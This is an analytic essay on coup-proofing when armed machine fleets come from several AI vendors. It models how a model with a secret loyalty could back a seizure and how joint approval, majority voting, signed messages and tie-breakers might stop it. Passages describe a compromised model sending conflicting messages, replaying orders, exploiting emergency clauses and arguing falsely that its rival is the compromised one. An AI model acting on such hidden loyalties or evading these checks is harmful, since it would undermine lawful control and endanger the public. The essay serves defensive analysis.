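| All | 1/2 | 3 | 5 |
| Half | 1/3 | 4 | 7 |
| A quarter | 1/5 | 6 | 11 |
| One in nine | 1/10 | 11 | 21 |
| None | 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Each fleet is likely to resist or wait as a whole unit. With three equal vendors and one compromised, both of the others must resist to outnumber it, and a plotter who keeps one commander waiting faces only an equal force. With eleven equal vendors, any two of the ten loyal fleets are enough. Extra vendors therefore protect against hesitation, and a state confident that every loyal fleet would act would need few of them.

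Guarding against a coup in this way can make forces less effective in war. *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (Pilster and Böhmelt, 2011) argues that coup-proofing damages leadership, initiative and coordination between units, and finds that the more a country coup-proofs relative to its opponent, the worse it does on the battlefield. The evidence concerns human armies, and machines might coordinate across vendors more easily than rival regiments do, but eleven separate fleets would be awkward to use against an invasion.

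Eleven comparable vendors may not exist. A post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, lists three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that have stayed within a few months of one another in capability. According to the post, even this closeness could end. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a lead of a few months may become an enormous difference in ability, and the leader's systems could become too strong for everyone else's combined to resist.

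The threshold formula can include such a lead. If each of the plotter's machines is worth k of the others', the threshold falls to r/(k + r). With machines twice as effective as everyone else's, a compromised vendor needs only a third of the force even if all the others resist, so the state needs four vendors. If they are ten times as effective, it needs twelve. A government could respond by giving the leading company a smaller share of the armed machines than its rivals, but that would mean deliberately fielding worse weapons. The Planned Obsolescence post considers keeping several companies at the same level, but points out that a tight race leaves them less time for safety work. It favors requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, so that nobody else is stuck with much weaker systems.

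Raising r is probably easier than finding more vendors. As with human officers, much depends on what each fleet's commander expects the others to do. Besides naming in law who may order the loyal fleets to respond, a state could hold exercises in which they do. A commander who has seen the other fleets turn out in an exercise has less reason to wait and see. Commanders also need a way of talking to each other that a plotter can't easily forge or cut. Otherwise, the best move for a plotter with one fleet is to repeat the trick with the assembled generals by falsely telling each commander that the rest have stood down.

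Developers may unintentionally be reducing the protection that multiple vendors provide. It is sensible to train a military model to be cautious when it can't tell who the lawful authority is, but if every vendor does this and no human order arrives, r is zero. A state could then buy from twenty companies and be no safer against a coup than if it had bought from one.

### When another vendor adds risk

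Adding vendors could even make a government less safe. The basic count takes the number of compromised vendors as given, but a government doesn't know that number, and each vendor it adds is one more that a plotter might control. Suppose each vendor independently has a 0.1 chance of being compromised, and one vendor's force is enough for a seizure. The risk is one minus the chance that no vendor is compromised, which is 0.10 with one vendor, 0.19 with two and 0.27 with three.

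If the plotter needs a majority of the force, the result reverses, and adding vendors lowers the risk. With three vendors, at least two must be compromised, and the chance of that is 0.028. With five, at least three must be compromised, and the chance is 0.009.

A state with three vendors faces a risk of 0.27 if one vendor can win alone and 0.028 if it cannot. By the resistance formula, which case holds depends on whether more than half of the remaining force would resist. Making sure that both loyal fleets respond would cut the risk from 0.27 to 0.028 without any new contracts. Adding a fourth and a fifth vendor while the loyal fleets stay idle would raise it from 0.27 to 0.41.

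If a tenth of the force is enough for a seizure, eleven vendors are enough to protect against exactly one compromised vendor. But if each vendor has a one-in-ten chance of being compromised, two or more will be compromised fairly often, and two of eleven hold more than a tenth of the force. The next table shows the chance of a seizure at that threshold, first for a chance of compromise of 0.1 and then for 0.01.

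| Equal vendors | Risk if each is compromised with chance 0.1 | Risk if each is compromised with chance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.096 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| 21 | 0.35 | 0.001 |

The risk drops between ten vendors and eleven because a single vendor no longer has a full tenth of the force, so the plotter needs two. At a chance of 0.1, though, eleven vendors still carry three times the risk of one, and twenty-one are no better. At a chance of 0.01, eleven or twenty-one vendors are safer than one, but five are almost five times as dangerous. A state that bought from only a handful of companies would be choosing close to the worst arrangement.

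With a very large number of vendors, the compromised share of the force settles near the chance that any one vendor is compromised, just as the share of heads in many coin tosses settles near a half. As the state keeps adding vendors, the risk therefore falls towards zero if the seizure threshold (the share of the force a plotter needs) is above that chance, and rises towards certainty if it is below.

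These figures assume that vendors are compromised independently, which would be false if they shared a supplier or a software flaw. They also assume that all the compromised vendors serve the same plotter. If two of three vendors were compromised but served rival plotters, each plotter would have only a third of the force, and the figure of 0.028 would be too high. Where one vendor is enough for a seizure, this second assumption doesn't matter, because any compromised vendor could succeed alone.

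The calculation also assumes that the chance of compromise stays the same as the number of vendors changes. That may be its weakest assumption, because rivals could make one another more trustworthy or, by racing, less careful.

### One Western project or several

A related argument concerns how many organisations should develop the most powerful AI. Some Americans favour a single national project that would merge the leading companies' work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar conclude that merging would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, though they say they are very uncertain.

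Davidson and Hadshar think secret loyalties would be easier to hide in a single project, since fewer independent people would have the expertise to expose them. Competing companies also have a reason to examine each other's systems and to look more responsible than their rivals. A single project could have checks and balances built into its design, but Davidson and Hadshar expect these to be less robust, because keeping them would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival".

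Critics of this position object that every additional project adds another chance of building a disastrous AI system. They argue that if one disastrous system can do more damage than several good ones can prevent, it is better to build as few very capable systems as possible and to check each one carefully. These critics believe that the threshold is very low because attack is easier than defence, and their conclusion follows from that belief. If the threshold is low enough for one bad project to succeed alone, three projects that each have a 0.1 chance of being bad are worse than one.

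The objection is stronger when applied to security. Suppose that a foreign intelligence service has a 50 per cent chance of breaking into one national project and, because it must divide its effort, a one-in-three chance against each of three companies. Its chance of breaking into at least one company is then about 70 per cent. If the service wants to steal a model, one break-in is enough, so the three companies are the worse choice. If it wants to control a majority of the country's drones, it must break into at least two companies, and its chance of doing so is about 26 per cent. Forethought adds that a single project might attract earlier and more serious attacks, so 50 per cent could be too low an estimate for it.

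The usual reply to the urn argument is that one good project may correct the others' failures. A company could publish a reliable way to make AI systems trustworthy, and its competitors would have no good reason not to adopt it. A sound vendor could also discover a secret loyalty in a competitor's model and report it before anyone acted on it.

In the hardest case, one compromised vendor is enough for a seizure. Suppose each vendor has the same chance p of being compromised. With one vendor, the risk of a seizure is p. With two, a seizure can happen if both are compromised, since neither reports the other, or if exactly one is and the sound one fails to notice. If a sound vendor catches a compromised rival with probability d, the risk is p² + 2p(1 − p)(1 − d). Adding the second vendor therefore reduces the risk only if d is greater than one half, whatever the value of p. At p = 0.1, it would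 reduce the risk from 0.10 to 0.01 if a sound vendor always caught its rival, but raise it to 0.19 if a sound vendor never did.

Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that present methods fall well short of one half when the inspector can only question the model. A rival with many attempts and a strong commercial motive might do better, especially if it could search the training data, but companies have good reason to keep that data from competitors. A government that hopes its vendors will police one another would probably have to arrange the access itself, for instance through an inspection team of specialists borrowed from several companies, who would see each company's data under a duty of secrecy.

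## Two vendors: deterrence, deadlock or open fighting

Under the formula n > m/q, two evenly matched vendors are unsafe because a compromised one would control exactly half of the force. Someone who only wants to prevent a seizure could reasonably object that if the other half resists, the coup ends in a standoff and so has failed.

### The case for stopping at two

If each vendor's machines can hold off the other's, a plotter has to capture both companies. The probability of that is 0.01 if each has a 0.1 chance of being compromised, compared with 0.10 for a single vendor. With three vendors, any two of which can win together, the probability rises to 0.028 because the plotter has three pairs to choose from.

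A standoff also tends to hurt plotters more than governments. If Singh is right that coups succeed because everyone expects them to, a rival fleet that still holds the bridges on the second morning badly damages the plotters' chances. Legislators can meet in another city, and officers who were waiting to see who would win have a reason to keep waiting. Like Quinlivan's parallel armies, the rival fleet doesn't need to be able to win a war. Two vendors are also easier to inspect than five, and their fleets are easier to use together against an invasion.

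With two vendors, standoffs become fairly common. The probability that exactly one vendor is compromised is 0.18. If every compromised vendor acted, having two vendors instead of one would reduce the chance of a seizure from 0.10 to 0.01, but it would also create a 0.18 chance of two armed fleets facing each other in the capital.

Deadlock protects a state well against an outsider who has to take something from it, but much less well against an incumbent. A president who wants to stay past the end of a term may only have to prevent a vote, and a standoff can be enough to do that. Suppose President Yoon's troops had kept South Korea's lawmakers out of the Assembly in 2024, and a second force had been strong enough to confine those troops to the building but too weak to clear the doors. The lawmakers could not have voted to lift martial law, so it would have stayed in place.

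### What the balance depends on

If we crudely assume that the stronger side wins, then with two equal fleets, one vendor's fleet can beat the other's as soon as its drones are slightly better. With three equal fleets, one vendor's drones would have to be more than twice as good as the others' before its fleet could beat the other two together. A software update can improve a whole fleet overnight, so a ministry that buys equal numbers of drones from each vendor may not have equal forces a few months later.

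The balance also deters only people who can judge the two sides' relative strength. Generals can count tanks, but outsiders find it hard to judge how good the model flying a drone is, and vendors have commercial reasons to keep that secret. A plotter who overrates A's fleet may start a fight and lose.

Even a balance that everyone can see can fail if attacking first gives an advantage. Suppose each side has 1,000 drones and a surprise attack destroys 300 before the victim can respond. Whichever side attacks first then has 1,000 drones against 700. A commander who would much rather have peace may still attack out of fear. Suppose she values continued peace at 1, being attacked first at 0 and attacking first at 0.6. She does better by attacking if she thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that the other side is about to attack. If she values attacking first at 0.9, the threshold falls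 to 10 per cent. The other commander faces the same choice, so fighting could start even if both are loyal. Drones probably make this problem worse than it was with regiments, because the opening exchange might last only minutes.

Finally, the two sides must not act together. A plotter who controls one of two vendors has only one bargain left to strike.

### Sudan: the guard joins the coup

Sudan had two forces of roughly equal strength in its capital, and within four years they conspired together and then went to war with each other.

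Omar al-Bashir ruled Sudan from 1989. In 2013 he formed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) out of Arab militias that had fought rebels in the western region of Darfur and committed atrocities against civilians there. A 2017 law put the RSF directly under the president, and it became in effect his personal guard, according to *Power Relations in Sudan after the Fall of Bashir* (Kurtz, 2024). The political scientist Bolte writes that Bashir meant it to deter a coup by the army. The RSF's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, grew rich on gold and on sending fighters to Yemen for the Gulf states. Bashir also built up the intelligence service, which had its own armed units, so in 2019 he had two counterweights to the army.

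Protests over bread prices began in December 2018, and from 6 April 2019 a crowd camped outside army headquarters in the capital, Khartoum. *Surviving revolution and democratisation* (Verhoeven, 2023) uses more than 100 interviews with soldiers, spies and politicians to reconstruct what followed. The intelligence chief and Hemedti concluded that the regime could not be saved. The army's generals joined them because they feared being outflanked if those two moved first. Army commanders physically stopped militia units that Bashir had ordered to clear the camp, and on 11 April the three forces removed him together. Bashir had set them to watch each other, and removing him was the easiest way for them to keep the peace. Kurtz thinks they cooperated partly to avoid fighting one another, which would have endangered the privileges of all three.

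The rivalry gave the protesters some protection that spring. Kurtz argues that the divided generals couldn't crush the protests outright, because if one force had started killing on a large scale, another might have sided with the crowd. But on 3 June security forces, mostly RSF units, destroyed the camp and killed more than 120 people. Hundreds of thousands nevertheless marched again on 30 June, and in August the generals agreed to share power with civilians under a prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok. The army's chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, chaired a council above the cabinet, with Hemedti as his deputy.

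### Sudan: the joint coup and the war

After Bashir's fall, the intelligence service had to give up its armed branch. The RSF recruited in many parts of the country and, by the estimates Kurtz cites, almost tripled its personnel within four years. Burhan and Hemedti now commanded the only two forces that mattered in the capital.

The army and the RSF had common civilian opponents. Ministers wanted control of the army's companies, and protesters wanted trials for the June killings. Verhoeven argues that the army made peace with its rivals because it came to see itself as the revolution's real target. Egypt's intelligence service reportedly mediated between the two forces in the weeks before the coup. At dawn on 25 October 2021, the army, the RSF and Sudan's intelligence service occupied positions around Khartoum and arrested Hamdok.

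When the generals removed the civilians, they lost the people who had kept them from fighting each other. Mass protests continued, foreign donors froze their aid, and no credible politician would front a military government. Burhan brought officials of Bashir's old regime back into the state, and they regarded Hemedti as a traitor. Hemedti began to talk like a democrat to win over the civilian parties. In December 2022 both men signed an outline agreement for a civilian government, but it left open how to reform the security forces.

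The hardest question was how to merge the RSF into the army, which the German research institute GIGA considers central to the struggle. Bolte explains that Hemedti would have lost his independence in a merger. This resembles De Bruin's account of why guards fight, though the roles differ slightly. The army at first accepted a plan to merge the forces over ten years, then backed away from it at the end of March 2023. Kurtz explains that neither general could make a believable promise because nobody above them could enforce it.

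Both sides moved troops to strategic places around the capital. Mediators worked until the night of 14 April and seemed to have succeeded, but fighting broke out the next morning. Kurtz writes that nobody knows who fired first, and mentions reports that army generals wanted to strike before they lost power. But Matthews, in *Sudan's Junta Chief Survived the Coup, but Can He Win the War?*, treats that day as a failed coup by Hemedti, and so does an article from The Fletcher School. The RSF captured the state broadcaster, shut the airport, closed roads and bridges and attacked the presidential palace, but Burhan escaped to military headquarters and could still give orders from there. The two readings are compatible, because a general would have struck first whether he expected an attack or wanted to take over the state.

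If the only test is whether anyone seized the state, the balance worked, because neither general had defeated the other. The army recaptured the palace in March 2025, after 23 months of war, according to ACLED's *Two years of war in Sudan* (2025). ABC News' *Tide shifts in Sudan's war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (2026) reports some 13 million people displaced and nearly 60,000 dead, though aid groups think the death toll may be far too low. The war was still going on at the end of November 2026.

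### How far Sudan resembles two vendors

Sudan is strong evidence against the idea that equal strength is enough to prevent fighting. Kurtz notes that the two generals understood each other's capabilities and that neither could expect a quick victory. He thinks parity itself raised the danger once there was no authority above both forces and no common opponent, and writes that the "coup risk thus became a war risk". But if Hemedti did plan a seizure of power, he was probably betting on capturing Burhan in the first hours, and a balance between whole armies does little to deter that.

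Sudan is much weaker evidence of how often two forces end up fighting. It is a single case, famous because things went so badly. Saudi Arabia has kept an army and a National Guard side by side for decades without a war between them. Sudan also never had exactly two forces for long. Its intelligence service was a third armed body, and it took part in both coups instead of preventing them.

The generals also differed from AI companies in that each wanted to run the country and had foreign patrons and a business empire. Kurtz estimates that the army controlled about a quarter of the economy and the RSF almost half. A company with a contract for drone software has far less to fight with, unless it secretly controls the drones. In a working democracy, an elected government would also stand above both fleets, but that matters only if the fleets obey it. GIGA points out that the army and the RSF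 were both formally under Burhan's command. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ambivalence About Sudan's Conflict* (2023) calls the competition between them inevitable because the lines of authority were so unclear. Kurtz's evidence that civilians restrained the competition for two years suggests that "inevitable" is too strong.

The timing of the war should worry a defence ministry more than the parity does. The war began when the state was about to merge two forces into one. A ministry creates a similar situation when it announces that it will standardise on vendor A and retire vendor B's systems within the year, because anyone who secretly controls B's machines must then use them before they are retired or lose the chance. A ministry would be wise to disarm B's fleet before announcing the change.

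The defections now shifting the war may not carry over to machine fleets. ABC News reports that senior RSF commanders have been changing sides almost weekly under an army amnesty, bringing hundreds of fighters with them. The standoff in Damascus in 1984 also eased partly because men left the weaker side. Drones can't accept an amnesty, so two machine fleets might stay deadlocked until one ran out of drones or somebody broke into its software.

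### Two keys

This fighting cannot happen if the state requires both vendors to approve any use of the same weapons, instead of giving each vendor its own fleet. The best-known precedent for joint approval is the two-person rule for handling nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* defines the aim as ensuring that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive.

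The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires both members of such a pair to have passed a reliability programme, to know the safety requirements of the task and to be able to spot a wrong act promptly. Two people with only interim certification cannot pair up. Guards who control entry to the area cannot count as partners for the people inside it.

Most of this applies to AI. A weak model paired with a far more capable one would only rubber-stamp its decisions. Two new, little-tested models shouldn't check each other, and whoever runs the access system for approvals shouldn't also supply one of the approving models. The Air Force also permits exceptions in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon. A plotter would look for that clause, since coups often begin with a declaration of emergency, as Burhan's did in 2021.

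The comparison is also weaker because police and soldiers can do harm by failing to act, whereas a nuclear weapon is usually safest when nobody touches it. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) worked out how the trade-off between harmful action and harmful inaction depends on the approval rule. They compared organisations in which two reviewers must both accept a project with organisations in which either can accept it alone. If each reviewer independently accepts a project with probability p, both accept it with probability p², and at least one does with probability p(2 − p).

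Suppose each vendor's model independently approves a seizure with probability 0.1 and blocks a lawful order with probability 0.1. If the state requires both approvals, a seizure gets through with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A lawful order gets through with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the system blocks it with probability 0.19. If one approval is enough, a seizure gets through with probability 0.19 and the system blocks a lawful order with probability 0.01.

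| Rule | Chance of approving a seizure | Chance of blocking a lawful order |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both must approve | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Either may approve | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The two rules give different results only when the models disagree, which here happens for 18 per cent of lawful orders and 18 per cent of unlawful ones. Sah and Stiglitz show that the choice between the rules depends on whether carrying out a disputed order does more good than harm on average. Because disagreement is equally likely in both cases, it doesn't help to tell whether an order is lawful, so the answer depends on how common seizures are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one order in a thousand is part of a seizure, a state that refuses every disputed order will block about 999 lawful orders for each seizure order it stops this way. That would be far too many if the orders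 were to shoot down incoming missiles. It may be acceptable for orders to send armed machines into a parliament, since lawful orders of that kind are rare and most of them can wait.

These figures assume that the models err independently and that neither is compromised. Two models with similar training might accept the same forged decree, which would make the chance that both err higher than 0.01. If A is compromised, its model will approve its plotter's order every time. The seizure then always goes ahead if one approval is enough, but if both models must approve, it goes ahead only when B's model errs, which happens one time in ten.

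### Who breaks the tie

When A's model approves an order and B's refuses, their answers alone can't settle which model is at fault. Computers that run two copies of a component have the same problem. According to EPFL's *Dual modular redundancy*, comparing the two outputs reveals that there is a fault but not which copy has it. The University of Pisa's lecture slides, *Redundancy in Fault Tolerant Computing*, describe a partial remedy, an added component called a comparator that runs checks and selects the correct output. Such checks work when a fault leaves a trace, such as an impossible value, but a compromised model could give fluent legal reasons for its answer and claim that the other model is the compromised one.

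The state can avoid the problem by refusing every disputed order, but then either vendor can paralyse it. Otherwise somebody has to settle disputes, and a plotter who controls one vendor no longer needs the other if he can win over this tie-breaker. Suppose he can do so with probability t, and each vendor is compromised with probability p. The risk of a seizure is then p² + 2p(1 − p)t. At p = 0.1 it is 0.01 if nobody can corrupt the tie-breaker, and 0.028 if the tie-breaker is as easy to corrupt as a vendor. If t is one half, the risk equals p, the same as with a single vendor, so a state that lets a pliable defence minister settle disputes may gain nothing from buying from a second company.

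Human troops could break a deadlock between the two fleets. If A's and B's fleets each hold 45 per cent of the force and human soldiers hold 10 per cent, the soldiers decide the outcome. They are harder to corrupt than a single official, because a plotter who wins over their commander still needs the soldiers to follow. But they have to turn up. If a deadlock suits the plotter, he only has to make the commander hesitate, and the troops may struggle to reach a parliament through a ring of drones.

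A court is better placed to judge whether an order is lawful, but courts are slow. South Korea's Constitutional Court took about four months to remove Yoon. A panel of judges on permanent duty could be much faster, but at the error rates above, the panel would receive 180 disputed orders in every thousand. If the models erred one time in a hundred, it would receive about 20, which looks manageable if the state requires joint approval only for a short list of dangerous actions.

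Judges also have no troops. Under joint approval this hardly matters, because the launcher stays locked until they rule. But if A's drones already surround the parliament, someone with weapons has to enforce the ruling. In Sudan, there was no binding ruling to enforce. Kurtz reports that the transitional government dissolved the old constitutional court and never appointed a new one, which left disputes over the interim constitution to a justice ministry that couldn't make binding decisions.

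Sudan's civilian ministers were the nearest thing it had to a tie-breaker, and the army and the RSF removed them together. Any tie-breaker faces this danger because it can block either side. A state could protect one by appointing several judges in different cities, any three of whom could rule. It could also give the deciding vote to a model from a third vendor. Nobody could arrest the model, and it would answer as quickly as the other two, but a plotter might hack it just as easily.

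## Three vendors: majority voting and what it requires

With a third vendor, a state can settle disputes between the other two by majority vote instead of sending each one to a minister or a judge. Engineers have studied majority voting since the 1950s, when they had to build reliable computers out of parts that often failed. They found that it works very well under certain conditions, some of which are hard to meet when one of the three vendors may be working for a plotter.

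### Two out of three

Majority voting among machines goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), he proposed giving the same information to several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them produce. With three machines, if one fails, the other two can outvote it. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, call this triple modular redundancy and calculate how much it improves reliability.

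Suppose each machine is right with probability p, independently of the others. All three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), so the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. If p is 0.9, majority voting reduces the chance of a wrong answer from 0.1 to 0.028. If p is 0.99, it reduces it from 0.01 to about 0.0003. But if p is 0.5, the majority does no better than one machine, and below that it does worse. Lyons and Vanderkulk conclude that redundancy can greatly improve a system that is already reliable and may harm one that is not.

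A majority check applies this rule to AI models, so an order goes ahead only if more than half of the vendors' models approve it. The table uses the same error rates as for two vendors, with each model wrongly approving a tenth of seizure orders and wrongly blocking a tenth of lawful ones.

| Rule | Approving a seizure, no vendor compromised | Blocking a lawful order, no vendor compromised | Approving a seizure, one vendor compromised | Blocking a lawful order, one vendor compromised |
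|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Both of two | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

With no compromised vendor, two-of-three voting cuts the rate of each kind of mistake to 0.028, which neither two-vendor rule can do. The models split two to one on 27 per cent of orders, and the majority decides all of these without outside help.

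Once a vendor is compromised, majority voting among three gives less protection against a seizure than two keys do. If A's model always votes for its plotter's order, the seizure goes ahead whenever B's model or C's makes a mistake, which happens 19 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent under two keys. The advantage of the third vendor is that a compromised one can't paralyse the state. A ministry might reasonably use two keys for sending armed machines into a parliament and two-of-three voting for most other things. It could also insist on better models. If B's and C's models erred one time in a hundred, the 19 per cent would fall to 2.

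Lyons and Vanderkulk considered parts that fail permanently and are not repaired, and a hidden loyalty that nobody finds fits that description fairly well. Suppose a vendor stays sound for 20 years on average, with the same risk of compromise each year. After five years a single vendor has a 22 per cent chance of being compromised, and the chance that at least two of three are compromised is about 13 per cent. After 14 years the two chances are equal, and from then on three vendors are worse than one. If a vendor stays sound for only five years on average, three become worse than one after three and a half years. Buying from three vendors therefore gives the state some time, which it has to use to inspect them and replace any that have been compromised.

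Lyons and Vanderkulk also found that voting more often makes a computer more reliable. They imagined a computer with a 37 per cent chance of finishing its task. If engineers divide it into 60 modules, triple each one and take a vote after each, the chance rises to 95 per cent. Votes on an order to fire could work in a similar way. Suppose each model has to check the officer's authority, the evidence and the law, and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly failing a lawful order somewhere in these three steps. One vote on the final answer blocks 2.8 per cent of lawful orders, whereas a separate vote on each step blocks about 1 per cent, because B's mistake about the evidence no longer adds to C's mistake about the law. Voting on each step helps only with accidental errors, since a compromised model can give false answers at every step.

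### Counting the votes

Majority voting needs a counter, and von Neumann allowed for the counter failing too. If the counter reverses the result with probability ε and each of the three machines errs with probability η, the final answer is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). With machines that err one time in ten and a counter that errs one time in a hundred, this is 0.037, compared with 0.028 for a perfect counter. If the counter errs at least one time in six, voting never improves on a single machine, however reliable the machines are.

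A vote counter under a plotter's control would do more harm than an unreliable one, because it would report approval whenever the plotter wanted it. If the counter is compromised with probability c and each vendor with probability 0.1, the risk of a seizure is c + 0.028(1 − c). At c = 0.1 this is about 0.125, which is higher than the 0.1 risk of buying from one vendor and holding no vote. Three vendors are safer than one only if c is below about 0.074.

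Lyons and Vanderkulk addressed this by tripling the counters as well, so that one bad counter would not make the system fail. That works inside a computer, where three counters can pass their results to three copies of the next module, but a missile launcher has only one trigger.

The Space Shuttle, NASA's reusable spacecraft, had the same difficulty with its steering surfaces. During launch and landing, four identical computers received the same data, ran the same program and sent the same commands. Sklaroff's *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* explains that the commands to a steering surface went to four separate hydraulic channels, which all pushed on the same mechanism. If one computer sent a wrong command, the other three channels overpowered its channel. The mechanism then bypassed any channel whose pressure stayed too far from the rest. The vote took place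 in the hydraulics, so no separate vote counter could fail.

A launcher could do something similar with wiring. The firing current could have three possible paths, one through switches that A's and B's models control, one through A's and C's, and one through B's and C's, so any two approvals would complete a path. Such a circuit is simple enough for several rival companies and a parliamentary inspector to check, and if nobody can update it remotely, a plotter has to tamper with the launchers one at a time. Someone still has to build the circuit, and it shouldn't be one of the three vendors.

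### When vendors depend on each other's reports

If each model sends its vote directly to an honest counter, three vendors are enough to withstand one that is compromised, and five are enough to withstand two. Fleets in the field may not have such a counter. Suppose a plotter has cut off headquarters, and the command systems of A, B and C have to decide among themselves whether to defend the parliament. Each system relies on the others' messages to learn what they have seen and intend to do, so if A is compromised, it can send B and C conflicting messages.

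*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a story about generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. Some of them may be traitors. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what he ordered. The practical problem came from a NASA-funded project on computers reliable enough to fly airliners, which Wensley, Goldberg and colleagues describe in *SIFT*.

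With one commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose first that the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must still attack, because a loyal commander told him to.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports what he heard. Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before, "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from his colleague. He can't tell the two situations apart, so he attacks. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2, who heard "retreat" from the commander, must retreat whatever Lieutenant 1 tells him, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

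A standing rule for conflicting reports doesn't fix this, because a compromised A can exploit either version of the rule. If B and C must hold still when reports conflict, A can keep both out of a fight by sending them different stories. If they must move on the parliament instead, A can use the same trick to send armed machines there at any time.

Lamport and colleagues use the three-general case to prove a limit for groups of any size. To cope with m traitors, a group needs at least 3m + 1 members, so four for one traitor, seven for two and ten for three. If six generals could cope with two traitors, three generals could each play the parts of two of the six, and a single traitor among the three would spoil only two parts. The three could then cope with one traitor, which the three-general case shows is impossible. The limit is the same even if the loyal generals only have to attack within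 ten minutes of one another.

With four members, the three lieutenants can solve this by telling one another what the commander told them and then each taking the majority of the three versions. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and repeat his messages faithfully, so they all have the same three versions and reach the same conclusion. If he told two of them to attack and one to retreat, all three attack. The plan they agree on may still be bad, since they will obey a treacherous commander who tells them all the same lie.

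### Signed messages and what they assume

Lieutenant 1 can't check what his colleague says he heard, but signatures solve this problem. If the commander signs each order and nobody can forge his signature, a lieutenant can pass on the signed order itself. A lying lieutenant then can't invent a "retreat" that a loyal commander never signed. If the commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, both soon hold two contradictory signed orders, so they know he is the traitor and follow the rule they agreed on for that case. Lamport and colleagues prove that, with signatures, three members can cope with one traitor and larger groups can cope with any number. The members would still need a loyal majority to win a vote, but they would all see the same votes.

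Three vendors might therefore be enough, and military networks already sign messages. But the proof depends on several assumptions, and a plotter would try to violate each of them.

The signatures have to be unforgeable, but Lamport and colleagues note that designers can only make forgery very unlikely, because a signature is just data. Stealing a signing key would be easier than forging a signature. If one company's software held the keys for all three fleets, that company could sign for all of them. Each message also needs a sequence number, or a plotter could record B's genuine order to withdraw after an exercise and replay it during the coup.

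Messages between loyal members have to arrive, and the members have to notice when one doesn't. To notice, they need a known limit on delays and closely synchronized clocks, so they can treat a message as missing once its deadline has passed. Jamming undermines both delivery and detection. The loyal members also need a connection that doesn't run through the traitor. If B's and C's systems can reach each other only over a network that A operates, A can drop the messages that would expose it. A ministry could easily overlook this when it signs a contract for cloud computing.

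### Sound computers that disagreed

Majority voting can also fail when the machines themselves are working. Lamport and colleagues point out that it assumes all working machines receive the same input, and one faulty sensor can send them different inputs.

This happened to the Shuttle on 13 May 2008, during fueling for mission STS-124. NASA's *Test Stories* reports that one of the four computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second one disagreed with the rest, and NASA stopped the countdown. During the investigation the last two disagreed as well, so that no two of the four agreed. None of the computers was faulty. A cracked diode in a unit that passed data to them had weakened some of the signals, and whether a computer could still read a weak signal depended on how sensitive its receiver was. Four computers were enough in principle to cope with such a fault, but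 the Shuttle's designers had not written the procedures for it correctly.

The Byzantine generals problem also affects airliners. Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, uses it to explain why an Airbus A330 lost all three of its primary flight control computers while landing at Taipei in June 2020. The aircraft stopped ten metres from the end of the runway.

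A plotter could create such a split on purpose by showing each model a different order. For example, B's model might approve an order to patrol the streets near the parliament, and A's model might then approve an order to enter the parliament building. The launcher or drone should therefore count two approvals only if both refer to exactly the same text.

AI models would also disagree more than the Shuttle's computers did. Those computers were supposed to produce identical numbers, so any difference meant a fault, but three vendors' models will word their answers and weigh considerations differently even when all are working properly. Asking for a yes or no on a fixed order avoids most of this disagreement. Where the answer is a quantity, engineers often take the middle value, which NASA notes does not require identical inputs. If the three models' estimates for a job are 10, 12 and 500 drones,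 the state sends 12, and one compromised vendor can never push the result outside the range of the two honest vendors' answers.

### Stopping the system that loses the vote

A Shuttle computer that lost the vote was harmless because it did not control the steering surfaces alone. Sklaroff writes that one computer could send wrong commands indefinitely while the other channels overpowered it, and that the crew could also remove it. Each computer added up its critical commands, sent the total to the others and compared totals. After two consecutive mismatches, it registered a vote against the computer whose total differed, and two such votes lit a warning on the crew's panel. The failed computer would then stop transmitting automatically, but only if the crew had switched that function on. The designers used dedicated circuits so that the failed computer didn't have to report its own failure.

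Under joint approval, the state can copy this. The vendors' models control switches on weapons that belong to the army, and a model that loses the vote controls nothing else. With separate forces, a compromised vendor's model controls the weapons themselves, the equivalent of the steering surfaces. If B and C vote that A's drones should leave the parliament, A's drones can stay. The vote then helps only by showing the loyal fleets and the public who is in the wrong. That may matter a good deal if coups depend on expectations, as Singh argues, but otherwise the outcome depends on force.

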